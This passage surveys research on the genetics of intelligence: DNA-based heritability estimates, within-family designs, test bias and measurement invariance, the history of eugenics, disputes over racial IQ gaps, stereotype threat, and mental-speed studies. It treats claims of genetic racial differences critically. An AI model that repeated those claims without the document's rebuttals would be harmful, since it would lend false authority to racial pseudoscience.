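A variant can also predict education without affecting it. It may be slightly more common in a region with poor schools, an example of population stratification. Parents who carry it may provide a different home environment, whether or not the child inherits it. Assortative mating makes helpful variants tend to occur together, so the estimate for each one includes some of the others' effects. The direct genetic effect is the effect of a person's own DNA on that person, excluding these other influences.

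### Heritability from unrelated people

A polygenic score understates the total influence of its variants because each estimated effect contains error. To estimate the total without knowing which variants matter, researchers can check whether unrelated people who are slightly more alike genetically also have more similar test scores.

They calculate relatedness by averaging this quantity over all the variants:

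(x₁ − 2p)(x₂ − 2p) / 2p(1 − p)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of copies of the variant that the two people carry, and p is the variant's frequency. The average is about 1 for identical twins, 0.5 for siblings and close to 0 for strangers. If we express two people's test scores in standard deviations from the mean, the expected product of their scores is the heritability times their relatedness. With a heritability of 0.33 and a relatedness of 0.01, that is 0.0033, which is too small to detect in a single pair but can be detected across the roughly 60 billion pairs that 350,000 people form.

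In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a refined version of this method to the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers. Earlier studies had mostly covered common variants, but this one included about 40 million variants, including some as rare as one in 10,000 copies of the genome. For comparison, they also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database.

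| Trait | Heritability from genomes | Heritability from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Years of education | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Body mass index | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Height | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Across 34 traits, estimates of genetic influence from DNA were on average 88% as high as those from relatives. For fluid intelligence, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The estimates for intelligence and education depended heavily on how the researchers adjusted for geography. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev reports that the estimates for the two traits were between 48% and 61% with no adjustment for ancestry or geography. They fell to 40–43% after an adjustment for genetic ancestry, to 38–40% after the researchers also grouped people by birthplace, and to 32–34% with smaller birthplace groups.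 The estimate for height hardly changed.

Much of the original figure must therefore have reflected where people grew up. But adjusting for birthplace may also remove real genetic effects. If able people move to prosperous cities and have children there, a child's birthplace partly reflects the parents' genes. Nobody knows whether the final adjustment, with 100 birthplace groups, corrected too little or too much.

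### Correcting for a short test

UK Biobank's test of fluid intelligence has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Its reliability is only about 0.61. Measurement error adds to the variance of the scores but not to the genetic part of it, so dividing by the reliability gives the heritability of whatever the test measures consistently:

0.33 / 0.61 = 0.54

The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* that Emil Kirkegaard and Cremieux, two bloggers who defend high estimates of heritability, make this correction. Alexander accepts it too.

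This correction is standard, but it also inflates any confounding left in the 0.33. A fair comparison requires correcting the twin estimates too. If twin studies give a heritability of 60% on a test with a reliability of 0.90, the corrected figure is 67%, so the correction narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

A British cohort with fuller IQ tests gives the correction some support. In *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues used DNA from 6,495 unrelated children to estimate heritability at 0.46 at age four and 0.56 at sixteen. The children all came from the area around Bristol, so geographic differences should affect the estimates less. However, many had missed a test, and the researchers filled in the missing scores using other tests and demographic data, which could have allowed family advantages to affect the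 estimates.

### Using the lottery of inheritance

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA at random. If both parents carry one copy of a variant, on average a quarter of their children will inherit no copies, half one and a quarter two. The family's income, ancestry and neighbourhood don't affect which copies a child inherits, so comparing these children is like running a randomised trial.

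Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, used this idea in 17 cohorts. They added the parents' DNA to the usual regression, inferring it from other family members' DNA when it was missing. The association with the child's own copies of a variant then estimates the direct genetic effect, while the association with the parents' copies reflects stratification, the home environment and assortative mating. An ordinary association study measures roughly the sum of the two, so a variant with a direct effect of 0.2 and a parental part of 0.1 would appear to have an effect of about 0.3.

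Common variants accounted for about 14% of the variance in education in the ordinary analysis but only 7% when Tan and colleagues used direct effects. For cognitive performance, the two figures were almost identical (18.6% and 18.8%). Laurence Howe and colleagues' 2022 study of 178,086 siblings, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, had reported a large drop for cognition, from 24% to 14%. The two direct estimates for cognition, 14% and 18.8%, differ by less than their combined margin of error, so the conflict between the studies is smaller than it appears.

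The ordinary results for cognition may be confounded even if the figures are equal. Tan and colleagues found that the ordinary and direct effects of individual variants were imperfectly correlated for nearly every trait, including cognition. They also suspect that the way people volunteer for studies makes the ordinary effects on cognition look too small, so two biases may partly cancel out.

Still, their result makes a very low heritability of intelligence unlikely. If the tests in these cohorts were about as unreliable as UK Biobank's, correcting for this would raise the estimate from 18.8% to about 31% (0.188/0.61), and that counts only the direct effects of common variants.

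Another design uses the variation in how much DNA full siblings share, which is half on average. Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006), in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings*, measured the share in each pair and found that it ranged from about 37% to 62%. If a trait is heritable, siblings who share more DNA should be more alike. The method covers both rare and common variants, but it is very imprecise because the expected differences are small. With a heritability of 50%, pairs who share 54% of their DNA would have a correlation only 0.04 higher than pairs who share 46%.

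### Are twin estimates too high?

The gap between heritability estimates from twins and from DNA is called missing heritability. For years the most popular explanation was that rare variants, which the chips did not read, caused it. Wainschtein's study found many of those variants' effects, but its total heritability estimate was still lower than those from twin studies.

Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. Three methods average about 30% across traits: Wainschtein's, a comparison of siblings, and a method used in Iceland that accounts for parents' DNA. Twin studies of similar traits average 50% to 60%. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is impressive. Estimates from relatives, who share environments as well as genes, are about 41%. Gusev thinks the remaining excess in twin studies arises because identical twins have more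 similar environments than fraternal twins do.

This argument is much stronger for the average trait than for intelligence. None of the 30% averages comes from a good test of intelligence, and Gusev himself calls Wainschtein's method the wrong tool for education and cognition, because it cannot isolate direct effects. For education, he cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that found a heritability of 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 26%. Alexander mentions a similar study of IQ that found 75%, also with great uncertainty.

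Defenders of the twin results point to the short test and the possibly excessive adjustment for geography. UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier and better educated than average, which may reduce the genetic variation among them. But Alexander notes that biomedical traits such as white blood cell count also have lower heritability in Wainschtein's data than in twin studies. A short intelligence test can't explain that difference, and neither can assortative mating, because people don't choose partners by white blood cell count.

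The estimates also come from different countries and generations, and heritability itself can differ between them. Even so, the evidence suggests that twin studies overstate the heritability of many traits. For intelligence, the size of the error is still unknown, and corrected DNA estimates could still be about 50%.

### Conflicting predictions within families

Researchers can also check whether the sibling with the higher polygenic score does better on tests. In Okbay's study, adjusting for parents' polygenic scores roughly halved the association between a person's own score and their education. The results for cognition conflict.

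| Sample | Pairs | Correlation in the population | Effect within families | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British twins aged 7 to 10 | about 1,060 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| The same twins aged 12 to 16 | about 1,060 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 52% |
| The same twins aged 25 | about 1,060 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| UK Biobank siblings | 4,642 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
| American children aged 9 to 10 | 736 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 96% |

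The first three rows come from fraternal twins in the Twins Early Development Study, which recruited families in England and Wales. The other two come from Herasight, a company that sells polygenic scores to parents choosing among embryos. Its employees published these results in 2026 but withheld the scoring method as a trade secret. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejection for that reason, and the editors conceded that outsiders can't verify how much variance the score predicts.

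Differences between the samples may explain more of the conflict than the company's secret method does. The twins' families were broadly representative of the country, while UK Biobank's volunteers are better off than average, which leaves less room for family background to inflate the correlation in the population. When the twin researchers adjusted for family social position, their average ratio for cognitive and educational traits rose from 57% to 78%. The secret method is probably not the main reason, because the company's researchers also built a score from published data, of the kind used for the twins, and report that it held up within families too.

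Results for school achievement vary even more. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes between 10% and 65% of the scores' predictive power to environmental confounding, with no clear pattern across countries' school systems. Parents may cause some of this confounding. *Estimating effects of parents’ cognitive and non-cognitive skills on offspring education using polygenic scores* estimates that parents' indirect effects account for about 40% of the association between a cognitive polygenic score and education.

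In every sample, though, the sibling with the higher score tended to do better on cognitive tests. That is good evidence that some of these variants, or others close to them, affect ability.

### Why the largest sibling study leaves out intelligence

*Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* (Loïc Yengo and colleagues, 2026) used data from customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe to study 14 traits, including height, smoking and asthma, but not education or cognitive ability. In *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, Turkheimer (2026) reports that the reason given was "ethical restrictions" and calls the omission foolish.

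Yengo's data had more than six times as many pairs as the earlier study of education, so an estimate for education would have had a standard error of about 4 points instead of 9.5. The closest thing to a psychological measure in the data was one question about whether people prefer talking or listening. Turkheimer thinks DNA studies as a whole now put the heritability of behaviour at about half the old twin estimates, but Yengo's results can't show whether that holds for intelligence.

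### Rare variants and the growing child

Rare variants account for about 43% of the genomic heritability of education, a larger share than for any other trait Wainschtein and colleagues studied. A rare variant that damages a gene can greatly reduce a carrier's ability, but few people carry any particular one. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain only about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance.

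In the Bristol children, the influence of common variants grew between ages four and sixteen, while the influence of damaging rare variants shrank. Both trends remained when the researchers accounted for parents' DNA. The growth was modest. An extra standard deviation on the education score predicted an IQ advantage about 0.6 points larger at sixteen than at four. Only 1,012 children had taken the test at four, so the early results depend heavily on the filled-in scores.

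The fading effect of rare variants may help explain why some parents of children with an intellectual disability carry the same variant as their child but have no obvious disability. University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* suggests that carriers may grow out of the variant's early effects.

Genetic correlations measure how much the variants that affect one trait also affect another. The correlations between IQ at different ages were indistinguishable from 1, so largely the same common variants seem to matter throughout childhood. This fits the twin evidence that early genetic differences have growing effects. The small rise in heritability, from 0.46 to 0.56, could be due to chance.

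### A genetic g

Genetic correlations between mental tests are positive too. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven tests, mostly with UK Biobank data, and extracted a general factor from the genetic correlations. This genetic g accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in each test, with a range of 9% to 95%. Genetic influences on ability are therefore largely shared across tests, although those on some tests are mostly specific to that test.

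These genetic correlations don't explain why g exists, since they could come from shared processes or from abilities strengthening one another. Assortative mating can also create a genetic correlation between traits that share no genes. If people with large vocabularies tend to marry people who are good with numbers, their children will inherit both kinds of variants together. Tan and colleagues found signs of such effects across many traits. For example, the genetic correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 to −0.07 when they used direct genetic effects.

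### Scores in other populations

Most of these studies cover people of European ancestry, and their polygenic scores predict less well in other populations. A SNP in a score is often only a marker for a nearby variant that has the real effect, and the two may be less strongly correlated in another population. Variants also differ in frequency between populations, and their effects may depend on the environment. Among American children, Herasight's score kept 89% of its effect in Hispanic children and 66% in African American children, so it explained less than half as much variance in the latter group. The estimate for East Asian children was 59%, but it came from only 136 children.

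East Asian data suggest that many of the same variants matter in East Asians as in Europeans. In 2024 Tzu-Ting Chen and colleagues studied the education of about 176,000 people in Taiwan and Korea and found a high genetic correlation with European results. In a Chinese cohort, however, Tan and colleagues found that the heritability of education was higher when estimated from direct effects than from ordinary ones, the reverse of the European pattern. They suspect the cause is unrepresentative recruitment or an association between helpful variants and worse environments, and they say more East Asian samples are needed to find out whether the pattern is general. Because stratification and poor portability can both shift a group's average score, comparing average scores across ancestry groups does not show how the groups differ in genetic influences on ability.

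## Comparing groups: test bias, eugenics and the dispute over causes

Two groups can have different average IQ scores because they differ in ability or because the test works differently for them. A child who doesn't know a word in the instructions, for example, may fail a puzzle that they could otherwise solve. Before asking why groups differ, researchers therefore need to check for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability get the same score on average regardless of their group.

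### Checking a test for bias

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, use this model of a person's score on one subtest:

y = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's ability, and the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, a point researchers usually set at the average of one group. ε covers measurement error and any skill specific to that subtest.

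Researchers fit the model to both groups at once. They add one requirement at a time and check whether the model still fits:

1. The same subtests measure the same abilities in both groups.
2. The loadings are equal.
3. The intercepts are equal.
4. The variances of ε are equal.

Many researchers have checked only the loadings, which is a serious mistake. Suppose two groups take the four subtests from the invented battery used earlier to extract g. In one case, the second group's average g is half a standard deviation lower than the first's. In the other, the groups have the same average g, but the second group speaks another language at home, and its vocabulary intercept is one standard deviation lower.

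| Subtest | Loading | Gap if g differs | Gap if only the vocabulary intercept differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Matrices | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Digit span | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total, in IQ points | | 6.5 | 5 |

The total scores look much alike, but none of the 5-point gap reflects a difference in g. The pattern of gaps across subtests reveals this, because a difference in g affects subtests in proportion to their loadings and could not produce a gap on Vocabulary alone. Checking the loadings would not reveal it, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's score in a group leaves the correlations within that group unchanged.

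This happened with a Dutch children's test, the RAKIT. Earlier researchers had found equal loadings and concluded that the test was suitable for immigrants' children. Wicherts and Dolan compared 131 seven-year-olds of Turkish and Moroccan descent with 196 children from the Dutch majority, and found that three of the twelve subtests had lower intercepts for the minority children. One tested vocabulary, one involved telling stories, and one used names from Dutch fairy tales. Together, the lower intercepts reduced the minority children's scores by 7 IQ points, enough to send some of them to special schools by mistake. Of 110 studies of invariance published in 2005, only 27 tested the intercepts.

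An unequal intercept does not always mean that the questions are flawed. In Spain and the Netherlands, men had a higher intercept than women on a Wechsler subtest of general knowledge, perhaps because they knew more of the facts it tested. That makes the subtest a biased measure of verbal ability but not of general knowledge. The method also cannot distinguish a difference in g from a disadvantage that lowers scores on every subtest in proportion to that subtest's loading on g.

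Researchers check single questions for bias by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. If 60% of majority children with a total of 30 know a certain word, but only 35% of minority children with that total do, the question is probably biased. This works only if most of the other questions are fair, because otherwise the total is biased too.

### Predicting later results

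A test can also be biased in what it predicts. To check for differential prediction, researchers draw a line for each group that relates test scores to a later outcome, such as grades. If the lines have different slopes, the test predicts better for one group. If they are parallel but one is higher, a single formula for everyone will underestimate the outcome for the group with the higher line and overestimate it for the other.

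Studies of American tests have often found parallel lines, with the common formula predicting slightly better results for black and Hispanic students than they got. Measurement error alone can produce this. Suppose two groups average 100 and 85 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, and ability affects grades identically in both. If a student from each group scores 100, the expected long-run average is 100 for the first student but 85 + 0.9 × 15, or 98.5, for the second, because scores regress toward each group's own mean. The second student's grades will therefore tend to be slightly lower. Hajovsky and Chesnut (2022), in *Examination of differential effects of cognitive abilities on reading and mathematics achievement*, conclude that some apparent bias is inevitable whenever groups differ in their average scores on the predictor.

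A study of 3,127 young people from the sample that set the norms for the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a major American battery, found that the test's structure, loadings and intercepts were equivalent across racial and ethnic groups. After adjusting for parents' education, it found only two differences in prediction, both between Asian and white pupils in basic reading. Konold and Canivez (2010) likewise found that the few differences on a Wechsler scale for children had little practical importance.

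Other results are less reassuring. Hajovsky and Chesnut cite a study in which two subtests of a newer Wechsler scale worked differently by race, and *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* reports that well-known batteries have passed, partly passed or failed tests of measurement invariance, depending on the groups compared. *Measurement Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson V Assessments* (Wu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found the same structure and loadings across racial and ethnic groups on 57 tests from the latest Woodcock-Johnson. But the study, which comes from the test's publisher, did not compare intercepts, so it could not have detected a problem like the RAKIT's.

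Bias in the tests explains little of the gap between black and white Americans born in the United States. It can explain much more of a gap when people are tested in a second language. But even an unbiased test can't show why a gap exists. If lead in the water harms children's reasoning in one district, a fair test will show lower scores there because the children's ability is lower. Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that the outcome is fair, because a biased test will predict teachers' marks well if the marks are biased in the same direction.

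### Early tests and eugenics

Early testers compared groups without any of these checks. The English scientist Francis Galton compared them before usable tests existed. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he judged races by how many eminent men he thought they had produced, and put Africans two grades below the English and the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock through selective breeding.

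Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, brought Binet's test to the United States in 1908. He treated low scores as a sign of an inherited defect. In 1913 his assistants tested about 150 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants at Ellis Island, and he classified about 80% of them as feeble-minded. The immigrants had just crossed the Atlantic and answered through interpreters. His assistants had also left out people who seemed obviously bright or obviously disabled, so the figure could not apply to immigrants in general. Goddard suspected that poverty explained many of the low scores, and in 1928 he admitted he had been wrong to think feeble-mindedness incurable.

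During the First World War, Robert Yerkes and other psychologists tested about 1.7 million American soldiers, using one test for men who could read English and a pictorial one for the rest. One question on the written test required recruits to identify Crisco, a cooking fat, as a food product rather than a patent medicine, a disinfectant or a toothpaste. White recruits had an average mental age of about 13, which should have made the psychologists doubt the scale. Black recruits scored lower on average than white recruits, but black recruits from Illinois, New York and Ohio had higher median scores than white recruits from Mississippi and Arkansas. In 1935 the psychologist Otto Klineberg reported that black children who had moved from the South to New York scored higher the longer they had lived there.

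Carl Brigham used the army data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to argue that "Nordic" Europeans were more intelligent than southern and eastern Europeans. Immigrants who had lived in America for over twenty years scored about as well as people born there, while recent arrivals did much worse. The obvious explanation is that people learn English and American customs over time, but Brigham decided that the quality of immigrants had fallen. In 1930 he withdrew his claims and wrote that his study was "without foundation". He now thought that the army subtests did not measure a single ability and that such tests could not compare people who had grown up with different languages.

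By then, Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924. It limited yearly immigration by each nationality to 2% of the number living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Leon Kamin and Stephen Jay Gould later blamed the army tests for the law. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the records in 1983 and found that members of Congress had hardly mentioned the tests. Critics replied that eugenicists had presented the results to the House committee. But Congress had already restricted immigration in 1917 and 1921, so it would probably have passed a similar law without the tests.

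Tests did more direct harm when they were used to justify sterilisation. In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing institutions to sterilise people they considered hereditarily feeble-minded, and officials chose a teenager, Carrie Buck, for a test case. Her foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant; she said their nephew had raped her. On a version of Binet's test, Buck scored a mental age of nine and her mother just under eight. A social worker thought Buck's seven-month-old baby did not look quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The baby, Vivian, later made the honour roll at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

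### Jensen's argument and Lewontin's reply

For most of the twentieth century, black Americans averaged about 15 IQ points less than white Americans. In 1969 Arthur Jensen argued in the *Harvard Educational Review* that special programmes for poor children had failed to raise IQ. He estimated the heritability of IQ at about 80% and called it a reasonable hypothesis that genes contributed strongly to the racial gap.

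The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 with a thought experiment. Two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied bag grow in separate trays. Conditions are uniform within each tray, but the second tray lacks an important nutrient. Within each tray, every difference in height is genetic, so heritability is 100%. Yet the difference between the trays' average heights is entirely environmental. Heritability within groups therefore can't show what causes a gap between them.

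Jensen accepted the logic but thought high heritability made a purely environmental explanation unlikely. If heritability is 80%, the standard deviation of environmental effects is 15 × √0.2, or 6.7 points. For environment alone to explain a 15-point gap, the groups' average environments would have to differ by 2.2 standard deviations, and the average black person's environment would have to be worse than about 99% of white people's. With a heritability of 60%, the figures are 1.6 standard deviations and 94%.

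This calculation assumes that the gap comes from the same kinds of environmental differences that exist within each group. Segregation and discrimination affected nearly all black Americans and no white ones, like the missing nutrient in Lewontin's second tray. The Flynn effect is also a warning against the calculation, since the same arithmetic would rule out the 20-point Dutch gain, which happened anyway. (The comparison isn't exact, because the Flynn effect fails tests of invariance that the racial gap mostly passes.)

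*The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, revived the dispute. Most of the book is about IQ and social class, but in one chapter Herrnstein and Murray wrote that both genes and environment were highly likely to have contributed to racial gaps, without saying how much each contributed. In response, the American Psychological Association set up a task force, which reported in 1996 that nobody could yet explain the gap and that there was little direct evidence for a genetic explanation.

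### Changes over time, adoption and ancestry

A change in the gap within a generation or two can hardly have a genetic cause. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that black Americans had gained 4 to 7 IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. Jensen and the psychologist Philippe Rushton disputed their choice of tests. Murray, using other data, found that the gap had narrowed for people born up to the late 1960s but not for those born later. In national reading tests of seventeen-year-olds, the gap fell by more than half between 1971 and 1988 and then stopped shrinking. At least part of the original gap must therefore have been environmental, although this doesn't tell us what causes the rest.

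Adoption studies have given conflicting results. In Minnesota, Sandra Scarr, Richard Weinberg and colleagues followed children adopted by well-off white families. At about age 17, adoptees with two black birth parents had an average IQ of 89, compared with 99 for those with one black and one white parent and 106 for white adoptees. Jensen and Rushton took these differences as evidence of a genetic cause. But the children with two black parents had been adopted later and had lived in more homes before adoption, and both they and the children with one black parent grew up in a society that treated them as black.

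Other studies support an environmental explanation. In 1986 Elsie Moore compared 23 black children adopted by middle-class black families with 23 adopted by middle-class white families. The first group had an average IQ of 104 and the second 117. In Germany, Klaus Eyferth tested children born to German women and black or white soldiers after the Second World War. Both groups averaged about 97. The armed forces had rejected more black men for low test scores, so the black fathers were probably above their group's average, but Flynn calculated that this could explain only a small part of the absence of a gap between the children. None of these studies is large or well controlled enough to settle the matter.

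African Americans differ in how much European ancestry they have. In 1977 Scarr and colleagues estimated ancestry from blood groups in black twins in Philadelphia and found almost no correlation with test scores. This is weaker evidence against a genetic cause than it seems, because blood groups measure ancestry poorly and the expected correlation is small. If African ancestry averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, even a gap caused entirely by genes would produce a correlation of only about 0.14. In 2019 Jordan Lasker and colleagues, using DNA, reported that African Americans with more European ancestry scored somewhat higher. But ancestry is also correlated with skin colour, family wealth and neighbourhood, and adjusting for parents' education does not remove all of those differences.

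### Spearman's hypothesis

Jensen based another argument on Spearman's remark that the score gap between black and white Americans is larger on tests with higher g loadings. Frisby and Beaujean (2015), in *Testing Spearman's hypotheses using a bi-factor model with WAIS-IV/WMS-IV standardization data*, found support for a weak version of Spearman's hypothesis, in which both g and narrower abilities contribute to the gap. Earlier studies that used a full model, instead of just correlating gaps with loadings, had given unclear results.

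Even if the strong version were true and the whole gap were in g, that would not show whether genes contribute to it, because a poor school or lead paint could also lower g. Flynn added that an environmental disadvantage should lower scores most on complex tasks, which tend to have high g loadings.

### Stereotype threat

In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed that black students do worse on tests partly because they fear confirming a stereotype. In their experiments at Stanford, black students scored lower when told that a difficult verbal test measured their ability. Steele and Aronson had adjusted the scores for the students' SAT results, so equal adjusted scores without the threat meant only that the racial gap was about as large as the SAT predicted. Many people instead concluded that removing the threat removes the gap. Replication Index's *Hidden figures replication failures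 in the stereotype threat literature* (2017) also points out that the first experiment had 114 participants in six conditions, an average of 19 in each.

Later and larger studies have mostly failed to find an effect of stereotype threat, especially in women taking maths tests. Stoevenbelt and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2026) repeated an influential experiment in eight laboratories. Among 822 women, threat lowered scores by 0.006 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 among 45 women in the original. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* reports no effect among the girls in a sample of 2,064 Dutch pupils.

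There is less evidence on race. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect at a historically black university, whether the experimenter was a black woman or a white man, though they studied only one campus (Duke Today, 2022). Lawrence Stricker and William Ward found that asking people about their race or sex before real tests made no significant difference (Replication Index).

The psychologist Mary Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, replies that threat should lower scores only when a test is very hard and matters to the person taking it. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects on women's maths scores have faded but those on black people's scores have not. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* objects that the theory must specify in advance when the effect should appear, since otherwise any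 failure can be explained away. In a better test now under way, *PSA005*, the Psychological Science Accelerator set out to recruit about 2,700 black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering threat.

Measurement invariance is another reason to doubt that stereotype threat explains much of the gap. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen's *Stereotype threat and group differences in test performance* (2005) treated threat as measurement bias and detected it in three experiments with the kind of model described above. If threat substantially lowered black Americans' scores, the intercepts of American test batteries should usually differ by race, but they mostly don't.

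### National IQ data

The evidence for comparisons between countries is much weaker. In 2002 the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published average IQs for 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for the developmentally disabled, and a later version of the database used 19 people to represent Angola. Lynn put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies in 2010, using explicit rules for which to include, they got an average of about 80 by British norms. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Britain.

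Other researchers have built on these numbers, including some who favoured environmental explanations. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) reports that *Proceedings B* retracted a 2010 paper that used the numbers to argue that infectious disease was the best predictor of national IQ. The psychologist Rebecca Sear, who campaigns for such retractions, says in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the database has no scientific merit. Some people who think genes contribute to racial gaps also reject Lynn's work. The magazine Aporia quotes one of them, the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, calling it "profoundly flawed".

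### What experts and geneticists conclude

Intelligence researchers have been more open to a partly genetic explanation than geneticists have. In a 1984 survey of 661 American experts, mostly psychologists and educational researchers, 45% thought that both genes and environment contributed to the IQ gap between black and white Americans, 15% said environment alone and 1% said genes alone. The rest gave no opinion or thought the data insufficient. In a survey that Heiner Rindermann and colleagues published in 2020, respondents on average attributed about half of the gap to genes. About four in five of those invited did not take part, so the 2020 survey is a poor guide to what the field believes.

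Most geneticists who have written about the subject reject the genetic explanation. Racial categories are a crude guide to ancestry, and most human genetic variation occurs within populations, not between them. This does not by itself rule out an average genetic difference in some trait, but nobody has shown one for intelligence. Polygenic scores can't show one, because they carry over poorly between populations. In 2021 the biologist Kevin Bird looked for signs that natural selection had acted differently in Africans and Europeans on genetic variants linked to education, and found none.

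There is good evidence that environment causes part of the gap and no sound evidence that genes cause any of it. Existing methods can't show that the genetic contribution is exactly zero, or which group it would favour if there were one. A stronger test would compare full siblings of mixed African and European ancestry, who grow up in the same home but by chance inherit different shares of DNA from each ancestry. Those shares usually differ by only a few percentage points, so the study would need very many families. Even then, other people could treat the siblings differently because of differences in their skin colour.

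## Relating scores to mental speed, working memory and the brain

IQ tests show that some people solve harder problems than others, but not what their minds or brains do differently. To find out, researchers scan people's brains or give them tasks so simple that almost everyone gets them right, then correlate the results with test scores. Mental speed, working memory and brain size all correlate with g, but none correlates closely enough to be the single cause Spearman had in mind.

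### Reaction time and inspection time

In a simple reaction-time task, people press a button as soon as a light comes on. In a four-choice task, they press whichever of four buttons matches the light that comes on. In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported that among 900 Scots in their fifties, those who reacted faster tended to score higher on an intelligence test, with a correlation of 0.31 for the simple task and 0.49 for the four-choice one. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of only 0.24 across all kinds of speed measures. Many of those studies tested students, whose intelligence scores vary less than the general population's, and this probably lowered the figure.

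Inspection-time tasks don't require a quick response, so faster fingers can't explain why people with high IQ scores do better on them. A screen shows two vertical lines, one clearly longer than the other, for a few hundredths of a second, then covers them with another shape so that no afterimage remains. People take as long as they like to say which line was longer. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they are reliably right. In a 2001 meta-analysis of about 4,200 people, Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler found that shorter inspection times correlated with higher IQ at 0.30, or 0.51 after correction for measurement error and range restriction. As with job performance, the corrected figure is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the correction.

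### Separating speed from caution

Someone can respond quickly because they take in information faster or because they settle for less of it. Researchers separate the two with the drift-diffusion model, which the American psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence from moment to moment and responds once the balance of evidence reaches the boundary for one of the answers. The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up on average. The distance between the boundaries, a, is how much evidence the person wants before responding, so it measures caution. The time needed to see the display and move a finger is t. If the person starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then:

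share of correct responses = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average response time = t + (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

Here are three invented people, each with a t of 0.3 seconds:

| Person | v | a | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.64 seconds |
| Gathers evidence faster | 3 | 1.5 | 99% | 0.54 seconds |
| Less cautious | 2 | 1.18 | 91% | 0.54 seconds |

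The person who gathers evidence quickly and the less cautious person have the same reaction time but different error rates. Researchers estimate v, a and t from each person's errors and spread of response times.

Drift rate turns out to be the part that matters for intelligence. In 2020 Veronika Lerche and colleagues gave 125 people 18 tasks with verbal, numerical and pictorial content. People with a high drift rate on one task tended to have one on the others, and this general drift rate was strongly related to general intelligence. Caution has no consistent relation to it. (Caution does matter for age comparisons. A 2022 analysis of more than a million people found that much of the slowing before age 60 comes from greater caution and slower movements.)

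A high drift rate doesn't have to mean fast nerve cells, though. Someone whose attention often wanders also gathers less useful evidence per second.

### Working memory

Researchers usually measure working memory with tasks that combine remembering and processing. In one task, a person alternates between checking whether a sum is right and seeing a new letter, then recalls all the letters in order.

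Two reviews published in 2005 gave different estimates of how closely working memory relates to intelligence. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues averaged results from 86 samples and found a correlation of 0.48 with g, after correcting for measurement error. Michael Kane and colleagues reanalysed 14 datasets with more than 3,000 people and found a correlation of 0.72 with fluid intelligence. Kane's group used factors based on several tasks, which removes the effects of skills specific to any one task as well as measurement error. Their figure is therefore the better estimate of how closely the underlying abilities are related, and it implies that they share about half their variance. Some of the relationship between working memory and IQ arises because the Wechsler scales include working-memory subtests.

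### Speed, capacity or control of attention

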